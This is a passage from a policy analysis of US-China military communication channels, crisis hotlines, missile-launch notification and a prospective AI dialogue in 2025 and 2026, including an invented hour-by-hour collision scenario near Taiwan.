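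The restored channels are unlikely to have caused the decline in risky flying, because American officials reported it before Austin and Dong had spoken and at about the time the maritime meetings were resuming. Risky flying had also begun to increase in autumn 2021, when the maritime consultations were still running and nearly a year before China cut the channels.

Chinese forces fired water cannon at Philippine boats resupplying an outpost on Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, during the same months that they were leaving American aircraft alone. If poor training or misunderstanding had caused the earlier intercepts, they would probably have declined gradually and for every country. A sudden change towards one country looks more like the result of an order. Xi may have decided to improve relations with Washington, and that decision may have led to both the restored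 talks and the safer flying.

Even with an accurate count of risky intercepts, an analyst could not tell whether Chinese pilots had changed their behaviour without also knowing the number of American flights near China, which the Pentagon does not publish in full. To use invented numbers, if flights fell from 100 a month to 50 and risky intercepts from eight to four, the rate of risky intercepts per flight would be unchanged. The Pentagon also decides which intercepts count as risky, and it has a reason to publicise them when it wants to criticise China.

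The channels may still have helped in ways the counts don't measure. If a Chinese pilot flew recklessly against orders, American officers could use them to raise the case with the PLA, and Chinese commanders could discipline him. In 2025 the American side still described the maritime talks as an effort to reduce unsafe PLA actions, which suggests that the problem persisted.

### The rebuilding of 2025 and 2026

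When Trump returned to office in January 2025, it was unclear which of these arrangements would continue. At least the maritime consultations did, with a meeting in Shanghai that April. In the autumn, the Pentagon declined to describe its communications with the PLA, according to Firstpost. The Watch, an American military magazine, cites a Politico report that the talks of 2024 and 2025 had not produced a reliable crisis link between senior leaders or between forces at sea and in the air.

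Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Dong first spoke in a September 2025 video call and met in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October, the day after Trump and Xi met in South Korea. Their public statements were still combative. According to TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests as China signals readiness to respond*, Hegseth raised Chinese activity around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, and Dong told him to "act and speak prudently" on Taiwan.

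The next day Hegseth announced that he and Dong had agreed to set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", as TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions* reported. He did not say how these would differ from the existing telephone link and other existing channels. Officials held policy talks in Washington that December.

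Contacts became more frequent after the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Hegseth went with Trump and was the first defence secretary since the 1970s to accompany a president there, according to Anadolu (2026). Later that month, officers met in Hawaii under the maritime agreement and reviewed how crews were following the rules of behaviour.

In its statement on the Hawaii meeting, China also objected to American "close-in reconnaissance", meaning surveillance flights and voyages near its coast. This old disagreement limits what the consultations can do. The United States wants Chinese crews to behave safely when they meet American ones, while China wants the Americans to come less often. Rules can make encounters safer, but China may think that safer encounters would encourage more surveillance.

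In July, Under Secretary of Defense Elbridge Colby met Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, at the Pentagon, as Robson (2026) reported for Stars and Stripes. Ma is a diplomat, so the meeting did not open a channel to the PLA.

Paparo's meeting with General Yang Zhibin was more important than his earlier call with the commander responsible for the South China Sea. Yang heads the Eastern Theatre Command, which would direct operations against Taiwan, and the other commander would probably matter less in a Taiwan crisis. Paparo and Yang met for the first time at a conference of defence chiefs in Victoria, Canada, held from 31 August to 2 September. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *美太平洋司令中国东部战区司令首度会晤 商讨降低误判风险* (2026), they discussed keeping communication lines open between senior officers and promoting safe conduct by their forces.

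One conversation at a conference is not a crisis channel, and neither side has announced a direct line between the two headquarters or a schedule of calls. The acquaintance may also be short-lived, since Yang took command only in 2025 and Chinese generals have been losing their posts often.

The crisis working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, met Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the PLA's office for international military cooperation. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. The Pentagon announced no new channel afterwards. China confirmed the meeting ten days later, according to Xinhua.

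Officers then held the annual maritime session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the Shenzhen summit. The American team came from the Pacific command, its fleet and air force, the coast guard and the Pentagon. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed measures to improve safety. According to the transcript in China Military Online's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), a journalist asked on 26 November what the measures were, and a Chinese defence ministry spokesman referred to the navy's statement and repeated its wording.

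At the same briefing, a journalist asked about reports that more than 100 Chinese navy and coast guard ships had been operating in the western Pacific before local elections in Taiwan. Some American analysts considered this a large, unannounced exercise. The spokesman said the PLA's training was legitimate. The reported activity is compatible with the friendly meetings because none of the channels limits how many ships China can send or where.

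Pentagon chief Hegseth and US Pacific Command head Paparo may visit China next. Stephen Orlins, then head of the National Committee on United States-China Relations, raised the possibility on 6 November, according to IBTimes UK (*Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing for a Diplomatic*). Paparo would be the first holder of his post to visit since 2015. A Chinese spokesman twice avoided confirming the trip.

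### The unfinished memorandum

On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries had agreed to speed up and complete preparations for a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. *SCMP*, Kommersant's Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, says that China proposed the idea in September. But the ministry's wording suggests that preparations had already begun by then, so September was probably when China first mentioned the idea publicly.

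In mid-November, people familiar with the talks told the South China Morning Post that progress was slow. The Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the document should cover, according to UDN's *防台海擦槍走火？美中研擬軍事危機協議 傳1原因進展緩慢*. One source thought that Beijing wanted to finish it, while American officials differed over how far to take cooperation with China. The sources are anonymous, and Chinese officials have an interest in blaming Washington for the delay.

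The two governments are not known to have signed the memorandum in Shenzhen or since. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* summarises China's account of the summit without mentioning the memorandum.

The argument over scope matters because a narrow text might add little. The 2015 annex already lets the two ministries notify each other of a military crisis by phone, and the rules of behaviour cover chance encounters. A Chinese analyst quoted by UDN considers these arrangements suitable only for tactical incidents such as a near-collision, and inadequate for a crisis involving nuclear weapons or for rising tension over Taiwan, the South China Sea or the Korean peninsula.

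A memorandum that covered those cases would be more useful but much harder to negotiate. American officials might worry that a passage on Taiwan would let China treat arms sales to the island as a breach of the agreement. China might seek limits on surveillance flights, given its complaint after the Hawaii meeting. The two governments could avoid both problems by leaving out the causes of a crisis and agreeing only on which officers will talk, on which line and how soon. The International Crisis Group has similarly urged them to make better use of the hotlines and rules they already have.

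## Using the military channels in a crisis

A Chinese officer who receives an emergency call from the Pentagon usually cannot say anything useful until senior leaders have agreed on a position, which can take hours or days. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, so a call will probably be too late once one side believes missiles are coming. The two militaries have a better chance of resolving a false alarm before either side believes it, but only if they decide in peacetime what a duty officer may say without approval.

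### What a crisis call has to do

A crisis call has to reach someone who can change what forces are doing, or who can quickly contact someone who can. The caller should give facts, such as a position and a time, that the other side can check with its own radar or crews, and say whether the event was accidental or ordered. The caller should also give the other side a reason to wait, for example by promising another message within the hour.

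In autumn 2020 General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, used the defence telephone link to assure his Chinese counterpart that Trump would not manufacture a crisis with China before the American election. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) gives part of the credit to unofficial contacts, which had passed Chinese worries to the Pentagon, so Milley knew what to deny. Beijing could check his assurance by watching American forces over the following days.

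But conditions were favourable. Nobody had died, there was no need for an answer within minutes, and China was the side that wanted reassurance.

### Why calls go unanswered

The main obstacle is authority. The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body that Xi chairs. China's defence minister, Dong Jun, does not sit on it. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* describes his job as largely military diplomacy, with no real power to decide. In 2021 Lloyd Austin, then US defence secretary, tried and failed three times to arrange talks with a vice chairman of the commission instead of the defence minister, according to reports cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

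Lower-ranking Chinese officers have good reason to avoid using the phone. Freeman and McFarland explain that an official who dealt directly with a foreign government could be accused of being under foreign influence, so nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have consulted one another and chosen a response. The American Foreign Policy Council also thinks officials fear saying something the Party has not approved.

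Even a call that both sides want takes time to arrange, because one side must give notice, the other must agree to talk, and they must then fix a time. According to the Jamestown Foundation, this process requires official approval and allows 48 hours for a response. The exception is a set of lines between Chinese and Indian units on their disputed border, where battalion and brigade commanders can talk immediately. The PLA can evidently give fairly junior officers advance approval to talk when it expects trouble in a particular place.

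Many Chinese experts also object to crisis channels in principle. They think American crews would take more risks near China if they knew a reliable phone link could help smooth over an accident, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Suppose a link halved the chance that any one encounter led to shooting, and Washington then doubled its surveillance flights. The total risk of shooting would be unchanged, and China would have twice as many American flights off its coast.

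Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power, a chance that quick reassurance would waste. Hu Bo of Peking University writes that major powers in a crisis also want to limit their adversary and keep their own freedom of action. Freeman and McFarland also cite his argument that China, as the weaker military power, cannot be as open with the United States as the Soviet Union was.

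Refusing a call can also be a deliberate signal. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, President Jiang Zemin would not take President Bill Clinton's call for several days. The Jamestown Foundation quotes Wang Xue of Nanjing University as saying that China refuses and delays calls to show resolve and put pressure on the other side.

According to the same analysis, when Beijing does not answer, its leaders see no immediate danger of escalation. This fits both the call China took in 2020 and the one it refused after the 2023 balloon incident. It would still be dangerous for American officers to assume this, because silence could also mean that Chinese leaders disagree or that nobody has permission to speak.

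The United States replies that its flights and voyages are lawful and will continue with or without a phone link, so ignoring calls makes them more dangerous but no less frequent. Ely Ratner, then a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 2023 that the difficulty of reaching the PLA in a crisis was "really dangerous", according to The Standard's *It just rang in crises US China hotline goes unanswered*. American forces have kept operating near China through years of unanswered calls, but that does not show whether a working link would lead to more flights, as Beijing fears.

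Beijing also wants Washington to address what it considers the root of the problem, American refusal to respect China's political system and core interests. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said on 1 December 2026 that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Maintaining that balance requires American forces near China, so his assurance is unlikely to change Chinese minds about hotlines.

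Views on military channels differ within both countries. Yorktown Institute's *The Chinese Military Won’t Talk To the US* suggests that American officials should worry less about hotlines and more about having too few ships and anti-ship missiles. But more ships would not help an American admiral explain that a drone had lost its control link. On the Chinese side, Hu supports a direct line between regional commanders, despite his doubts about American motives. Song Zhongping, a Chinese military commentator, said in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that the two militaries needed stronger communication to keep miscalculations from raising tensions.

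In Shenzhen, Xi said the major powers should communicate before acting on major sensitive issues, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. This would suit advance consultation on something like an arms sale to Taiwan, but it does not commit a Chinese officer to answer a call after a collision.

### Who is left to answer

The Central Military Commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two. On 28 August 2026 China removed Generals Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli from the state version of the commission, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported. That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who used to run its discipline body. The Party filled none of the vacant seats at its meeting in late October, according to The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

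Liu's removal matters most for crisis calls. He was chief of the joint staff, the post whose holder took Milley's call in 2020. Unnamed Western officials told Bloomberg that Liu was the PLA's most effective contact for managing risk because he was more willing than others to keep channels open (Institute for the Study of War's *Xi Jinping's Military Purges Leave Him Increasingly Powerful but Isolated*). HeadTopics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ* reports that a deputy is now doing his job and that nobody left on the commission besides Xi has a background in commanding operations.

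In October 2025, the Party also expelled Lin Xiangyang, who had led the Eastern Theatre Command opposite Taiwan. Yang Zhibin, the current commander, has met Paparo but may be wary of speaking to him in an emergency. The Jamestown Foundation's *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA* predicts that the removals will make senior officers censor themselves and obey blindly.

A smaller commission could speed up a reply, since Xi has fewer people to consult, or slow it down if every decision waits for him and his aides hesitate to wake him with incomplete news. The Institute for the Study of War expects Xi to take more personal control of risk management. No known emergency between the two militaries has tested the new arrangement. Scheduled meetings became more frequent in autumn 2026 despite the removals, but officers prepare for them weeks in advance with approved talking points.

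### An invented collision near Taiwan, hour by hour

This case is hypothetical. Times are in Beijing, where it is a winter night and early afternoon in Washington.

At 02:00 an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft loses its control link and hits a Chinese frigate east of Taiwan, killing three sailors. An American destroyer is 20 kilometres away. Its captain can speak to the frigate by radio under the two countries' rules for encounters, without asking Washington:

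> An uncrewed American aircraft struck your ship at 02:00. It carried no weapons and was not answering our commands. We are holding our position and can send medical help.

The Chinese crew can check most of this against the wreckage and their radar. The captain should not guess why the link failed, and he cannot speak for other American forces. The frigate's crew might acknowledge his message and then say nothing, as a Chinese crew did in 2016 after seizing an American underwater drone.

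By 03:00, Paparo and Yang would be the best people to talk, because they direct the forces nearby, but they have no known direct line. The Pentagon therefore uses the defence telephone link to request a call between the two defence ministers, and its attaché in Beijing delivers the same message in writing. The Pentagon gives the aircraft's route and the time it lost contact, promises to keep other drones at least 100 kilometres from the frigate until noon, and offers to share flight data. This is the best time to tell an accident from a deliberate act, since neither side has moved forces yet. But Dong needs approval to reply, and the Pentagon receives no answer.

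At 04:00 an AI system at an American headquarters wrongly reports that crews in eastern China are preparing to launch DF-26 missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and reach the American bases on Guam. The system has matched new radio signals with satellite images from an exercise the week before. The report is easy to believe after a fatal collision, and American commanders send eight bombers away from Guam so that a strike cannot destroy them on the ground. Chinese officers see the bombers leave and suspect that an attack is coming.

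Only Trump, or Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth speaking for him, could credibly deny that. The presidents' secure line would suit a conversation, with the defence link as a backup, but the message should also go in writing:

> We have moved bombers from Guam as a precaution. The president has not ordered an attack. We have an unconfirmed report, partly produced by AI, that you are preparing missiles. It may be wrong. Are you holding an exercise? We will write again by 05:00.

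Asking the question shows China where American sensors are looking. China could not easily disprove the report without revealing where its launchers are, and Xi may be the only person who can approve an answer. While American officers wait for a reply, they should look for a source that does not depend on the AI system, and they should not treat silence as a sign of either threat or calm.

At 05:00 the Americans write that they are still checking. At 05:30 an analyst finds the old images. The commanders recall the bombers, and Washington has to tell Beijing why they moved:

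> This corrects our 04:00 message. The report of missile preparations was a machine error, and we withdraw it. Eight bombers will return to Guam between 07:00 and 09:00.

The message that the report was false and the bombers are returning should go through the same link as the warning, so that the same officers receive both. The AI incident channel, once it opens, could carry a technical explanation later, but its staff could not order bombers home. Chinese commanders might suspect that the message is a trick to make them lower their guard. They could observe the bombers returning, but they would still have to take the explanation for the false report on trust.

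If Beijing took 12 hours to respond, as it did after the 2001 collision, its first reply would arrive in the afternoon. Diplomats would then deal with the sailors' deaths, and naval officers could go over the flight data at a special session of the maritime consultations, but both would come too late to help at 04:00.

### The delays and a missile's flight

| Step | Time taken | Half-hour missile flights in that time |
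|---|---|---|
| Chinese response to a call request, at the 48-hour limit | 48 hours | 96 |
| Chinese response after the 2001 collision | 12 hours | 24 |
| Finding the AI error in the invented case | 90 minutes | 3 |
| Written receipt from a duty officer (assumed) | 5 minutes | one-sixth |

The 2001 figure comes from Freeman and McFarland. Pacific Forum puts the time without an answered call at 24 hours, twice as long. Missiles fired from eastern China at Guam would arrive in well under half an hour, so the table makes every channel look better than it is.

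A phone call could not reliably confirm or refute a report that missiles were already in the air. Even an acknowledgment within five minutes would prove only that someone had read the message. An acknowledgment would be more useful earlier, around 03:00 in the hypothetical case. If the American commander had known then that Beijing had received his account of the collision, he would have had slightly less reason to believe the later report of missiles.

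### What to settle beforehand

Each military should name a duty post and staff it day and night. Naming a post rather than a person would keep the arrangement working when an officer loses his job. The duty officer would need standing permission only to confirm that a message had arrived and to say whether it had gone to the leadership. Chinese border commanders can already do far more than this in dealing with India.

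Written messages would make the military channels easier to use in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text hotline that lets the recipient acknowledge a message without formally replying. A Chinese officer could use it without improvising in conversation with a foreigner. The Jamestown Foundation suggests involving the PLA's political commissars, the Party's representatives in military units. A commissar on duty could vouch that the officer had said only what the rules allowed.

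The two sides should agree on a short message form in both languages. For a collision, the form would give the time and position, whether the craft had a crew or weapons, whether anyone had ordered the contact, and what the sender's forces would do next. Officers should practise with it every week, at night as well as during office hours.

They also need a standard message for correcting machine errors. It should identify the earlier message it withdraws and the forces that are standing down, and give a time by which the other side can see them do so. The sender would not have to explain how the AI system works. As with a notice of an AI incident, the recipient should keep its own precautions in place, in this case until it sees the forces standing down.

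All of this could go into the unfinished crisis memorandum. Freeman and McFarland also propose a non-political American coordinator for relations with China who would stay on when administrations change. This could reduce turnover on the American side, though Washington cannot control turnover in the PLA.

### Notice of missile launches

Advance notice of missile tests would have helped at 04:00, because American officers could have checked a list of planned Chinese launches to see whether a test might explain the activity. No known agreement requires China and the United States to give each other such notice.

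China test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine into the Pacific on 6 July 2026. An American official said that China had not warned every affected country and had given the others "only two hours' notice at best", according to Mint's *US Criticizes China Over Nuclear Missile Test in Pacific Ocean* (2026). China replied that it had notified the United States and other countries. Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* says that Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea learned of the test several hours before the launch. The accounts differ on the number of hours, but none suggests that China gave a full day's notice.

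In August, 41 countries including the United States asked for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches. They want each notice to give the missile class, launch area, time window and planned path, with warnings for ships and aircraft (Gokce, *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*, 2026). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, accused Washington of "blatant double standards" and called China's notice of its missile test a goodwill gesture (China Military, *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification*, 2026). China does not take part in the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement in which 140 countries promise notice of launches, so it had not broken a commitment under the code.

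China, however, signed a launch-notification agreement with Russia in 2009 and extended it in 2020. The United States and Russia have had one since 1988, so the United States and China are the only pair of the three without one. The nuclear risk dialogue announced in Shenzhen, which has no published agenda yet, would be a natural place to negotiate a US-China agreement.

Launch notices also avoid the dispute over warhead numbers. Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, argue that Washington should seek informal rules about dangerous military behaviour because China rejects verifiable limits on its nuclear weapons. Participants in the unofficial 2025 talks that Peach describes also suggested launch notices. China might worry about revealing where its submarines are, but a notice could name a wide launch area. Neither side should assume that a notified launch is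 harmless, since an attacker could use a test as cover.

### Testing the steps in an exercise

Chatham House has proposed that the two countries add emergencies caused by AI to their crisis procedures and exercises. The simulations by CNAS and by Lamparth and colleagues mentioned earlier had other purposes, and neither measured how long a Chinese officer would need to get permission to answer a call.

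In an exercise, American and Chinese teams could respond to the invented collision under two sets of rules. Under the present rules, the Chinese team would need approval from players acting as the Central Military Commission before responding. Under the new rules, a duty officer could acknowledge messages at once. Umpires would record how long each message took, whether either team moved forces while it waited, and whether the Chinese team believed the correction.

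Retired officers could try this before the governments do. The U.S.-China Military-to-Military Initiative already brings together retired four-star generals and admirals from both countries. Each set of rules would need several groups of players, because a team that had already seen the scenario would know the missile report was false.

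## Keeping the talks going through disputes

A dispute over an American arms sale to Taiwan is the most likely to stop the AI talks. China has broken off security talks several times because of Taiwan, whereas new American chip controls in November 2026 did not keep Trump and Xi from meeting three days later. No arrangement can rule out an interruption, but the two governments can shorten one by setting the date of the next session in advance. They can also make it less harmful by keeping the AI incident channel open even if one of them suspends the dialogue.

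### Disputes that could stop the talks

The arms package awaiting Trump's approval is worth about $14 billion, includes air defence missiles, and would be the largest American arms sale to Taiwan. Congress informally cleared it in January 2026, but the White House has not sent the formal notification that follows. The delay is the fourth major disruption of such sales in 21 years, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Holdup of US Arms for Taiwan* (2026). The administration says American forces need the munitions because of the war with Iran. But in May, Trump called the package a "very good negotiating chip", as Tom's Hardware's *Trump calls $14 billion Taiwan arms deal a 'negotiating chip' with China* reported.

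China could refuse to attend an AI session after a sale, or threaten to cancel a meeting to prevent a sale. According to *Arms, chips and communiqués* (2026), Beijing is thought to have warned Washington in mid-September that it would call off the summit if the United States approved the package. The presidents agreed to the AI incident channel at that summit, so a cancellation could have prevented the agreement.

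Delaying the sale does not end the danger. The German Marshall Fund expects Beijing to be angrier the longer Washington waits. Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought the United States might hold off because the presidents had two more meetings planned for 2026. Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute said in November that a decision could come after the G20 summit in December, according to Fakti.bg's *Expert*. The summits may therefore protect the AI talks for a few months but delay the dispute until the presidents have no meeting planned that it could disrupt.

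Chip controls cause friction more often. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in another company's data centre. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can cover chips already installed abroad if their use changes.

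A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and promised "necessary measures". Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule was due to take effect, and officials held a first working-group meeting on farm trade in Beijing soon afterwards, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. This is only one case, and the AI session reported for 27 November is still unconfirmed. China could have postponed it in protest, although no public evidence shows that it did.

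A newer complaint is copying through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This costs far less than matching the stronger model independently. In April 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them, according to the Los Angeles Times. If Washington punished a Chinese laboratory for copying, Beijing might withdraw its engineers from the talks. American companies might also refuse to explain their safety tests to a delegation that included someone suspected of copying.

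The memo also alleges that those copying the models strip out safeguards. That part of the complaint belongs in the AI dialogue. American officials would probably make more progress by asking how to keep models without safeguards away from criminals than by demanding an admission of theft.

Espionage cases can affect the talks indirectly. In November, Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia after confirming a relationship with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of being a Chinese agent. The Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported that she used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. China's foreign ministry calls the spying accusations "groundless", according to The Straits Times.

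Trump and Bessent said the case did not come up in their talks with the Chinese, according to Mint. But Rush Doshi, the former Biden administration official, argued that the controversy led to the remote-access rule. An arrest of someone who attended the AI talks would do more direct damage, because specialists on both sides would have a personal reason to stay away.

A change of leaders could end the talks even without a dispute. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a National Security Council official and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side in Geneva in 2024. Neither the channel nor the envoy's post survived the change of administration.

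Priorities can also shift under the same president. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). If Bessent left office, the dialogue would lose its main American sponsor.

Several of these dangers have dates attached:

| Date | Event | Danger to the AI talks |
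|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi expect to meet | An arms decision may follow |
| 10 January 2027 | The US-China trade truce expires | The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so a tariff fight could cancel a session |
| 19 January 2027 | Comments close on the chip rule | Washington may revise the rule, and Congress may pass stricter laws |
| Autumn 2027 | Chinese Communist Party congress | He Lifeng could leave his post |
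| January 2029 | Trump's term ends | A new president could drop the dialogue |

### Choosing the protections

If the two governments discussed chips in separate talks, a new export rule would be less likely to take over an AI session, as American controls did in Geneva. Washington has already kept chips out of its proposal for the incident channel. But responsibility for the two issues still overlaps at the top of the US government, because Bessent leads the AI safety talks and also heads the Treasury. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Commerce Department's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on chips.

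China would also gain less from a dialogue that excluded chip controls, its main grievance. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists how the talks relate to those controls among the issues the two governments still need to address. They could discuss chips regularly in the trade consultations. If the Chinese side complained about chips in an AI session, an American delegate could then say when officials would discuss the complaint.

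A mandate from the two presidents would give officials permission to meet. This matters most in China, where contact with Americans can be risky for an official without clear instructions. The PLA Navy described November's maritime meeting as carrying out what the leaders had agreed, according to Global Times.

But the talks then depend on two men, Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", The Straits Times reported. A written mandate that named offices instead of people would be more likely to outlast both leaders. American opinion on the talks does not divide neatly by party, according to Semafor, so briefing senior members of Congress from both parties could also help.

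A fixed calendar makes it harder for a government to let talks lapse quietly, because it has to cancel a scheduled meeting openly. The two militaries agreed in November on the topics for their 2027 maritime working group. The White House promised only that the AI dialogue would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the next session is late.

China could still cancel, as it did with the maritime meetings in 2022. If the AI dialogue met every three months and each session had a 20% chance of being cancelled over a dispute, the chance of completing eight sessions in a row would be only about 17%. At that rate, the two governments should expect to lose a session and agree beforehand on what happens next, for example that the two deputies will speak within 30 days and set a new date.

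Small technical groups attract less attention than ministers do. *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) explains that this might suit Beijing because Chinese officials often see trust as a condition for starting, while Western governments more often expect rules and openness to build it gradually. Xiao, who is at Tsinghua University, therefore recommends work that needs little trust, such as exchanging information on AI failures and accidents, setting basic safety principles for high-risk uses and discussing misuse.

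Junior officials can keep working during a dispute, as the farm-trade group did when it met after the chip rule. The comparison is imperfect because both countries profit from trading food and neither has to reveal military secrets to do it. Technical groups also cannot make political commitments. They could finish the incident form or compare ways of testing models, but Bessent and He would have to approve the results.

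The action plan agreed in Shenzhen could record all these arrangements. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* reports that the plan's contents and timetable are unspecified and that the announcement came from the Chinese account of the meeting. Xi's definition of the relationship the plan is meant to build includes cooperation as the mainstay, "moderate competition" and manageable differences, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump meeting charts course for constructive strategic stability in China-U.S. ties*. Xinhua presents this vision as guidance for the next three years and beyond, which would extend past the end of Trump's term.

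Putting the AI dialogue in the plan would connect it to a project that Xi values, but it could also expose the dialogue to every dispute the plan covers. Chinese officials could call a chip rule immoderate competition, or treat an arms sale as a breach of strategic stability, and suspend everything in the plan. At the same Shenzhen meeting, Xi warned the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan to avoid major setbacks, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

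American negotiators should include the dates and responsible offices in the plan only if the plan also commits both governments to answer incident notices regardless of how other talks are going. If China refuses that commitment, a separate exchange of letters would be safer.

### What the Treasury route costs

There are good reasons for Bessent and He to run the talks. A senior American official said it made sense to involve Bessent because he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer lead the administration's dealings with China, according to TRT Haber's *ABD, Çin ile yapay zekanın "ortak risklerini" görüşmeye açık olduğunu açıkladı*. He Lifeng, as a vice premier, outranks the foreign ministry officials who led the Chinese side in Geneva. Economic officials also still have tariffs and farm sales to discuss when security relations are poor, whereas a dialogue between defence ministries would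 be an obvious one for China to cancel after an arms sale.

The drawback is that the people responsible for nuclear weapons and military operations may not take part. For example, the two sides might discuss a duty to tell leaders when a missile warning rests on unconfirmed AI output. A Treasury official could not say how American warning officers label such output or promise to change the procedure, and He Lifeng has no authority over the PLA. The two delegations could therefore agree on wording that neither military had examined.

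The November understanding on military AI shows the danger. Bessent announced it in a television interview, and it appeared in no written statement, as VOA reported. An officer who had to apply it would probably have asked which operations count as "major".

Leaders may also give military AI too little time when they meet. Before the May summit, CNAS (2026) argued that it deserved attention on an agenda crowded with trade and the Middle East, because the two countries could agree on ways to prevent accidents without accepting unrealistic limits on military innovation. China had raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed.

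The choice of delegates caused trouble in Geneva too. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. China seems to have wanted something different in July 2026, when Quartz (2026) reported that Beijing was seeking technical engagement and would spend about a month deciding which ministries to send.

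Bessent and He could keep leading the talks and each bring a nuclear official and a military officer for the agenda items that concern them. If China withdrew its officer after an arms sale, the others could continue discussing criminal misuse and incident reporting. The PLA might refuse to send anyone to a meeting run by economic officials. In that case, each delegation could take written questions back to its defence ministry and bring the answers to the next session. That would be slow, but the answers would come from the people who operate the systems.

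### What Track II can hold in reserve

Unofficial talks can keep a proposal under discussion while governments are not speaking. In July 2025, while official nuclear consultations were suspended, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences held a five-day dialogue. Peach reports that the American delegation, led by Steven Miller of Harvard, then visited several organisations and two universities in Beijing.

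Participants suggested four kinds of work:

- discussing how to manage incidents at sea and in space
- giving notice of missile launches
- continuing unofficial dialogues so that experts can develop recommendations
- working together on the responsible use of new technologies that affect strategic stability

These ideas reached officials when the delegation met staff at the US embassy in Beijing and later briefed the two State Department offices responsible for strategic stability and China policy. But none of the four suggestions is known to have entered an official text because of the scholars' dialogue. The United States and China still have no agreement on launch notices. Their new AI dialogue overlaps with the fourth suggestion, but alarm over Mythos explains its revival better than the scholars' meeting a year earlier.

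The Track II dialogue on AI and national security that Hass and Edelman discussed had been running for about seven years by mid-2026, so it outlasted both the Geneva channel and the 2025 lapse in official talks. The timing matches a dialogue that Brookings and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua began in 2019, whose participants have also published a glossary of AI terms. The 2024 sentence on human control addresses a subject that experts in such dialogues had long discussed, but no official text credits them.

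Track II groups would be most useful if they kept finished drafts ready. One group could prepare the incident form in both languages, try it on past accidents and revise it every year. Another could test wordings on human control. If Beijing suspended the official dialogue, the work would continue, and officials could take up the latest draft when they returned. The groups should brief both governments regularly, since a proposal that only one side has seen can look like a trap to the other.

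Such groups also have limits. Chinese participants usually need official permission to attend, which Beijing could withdraw, and they may know little about their government's nuclear plans. American participants depend on funders who can lose interest, as the Pentagon did in 2019. An unofficial group also cannot deliver an emergency warning on behalf of either government.

### Objections to talking at all

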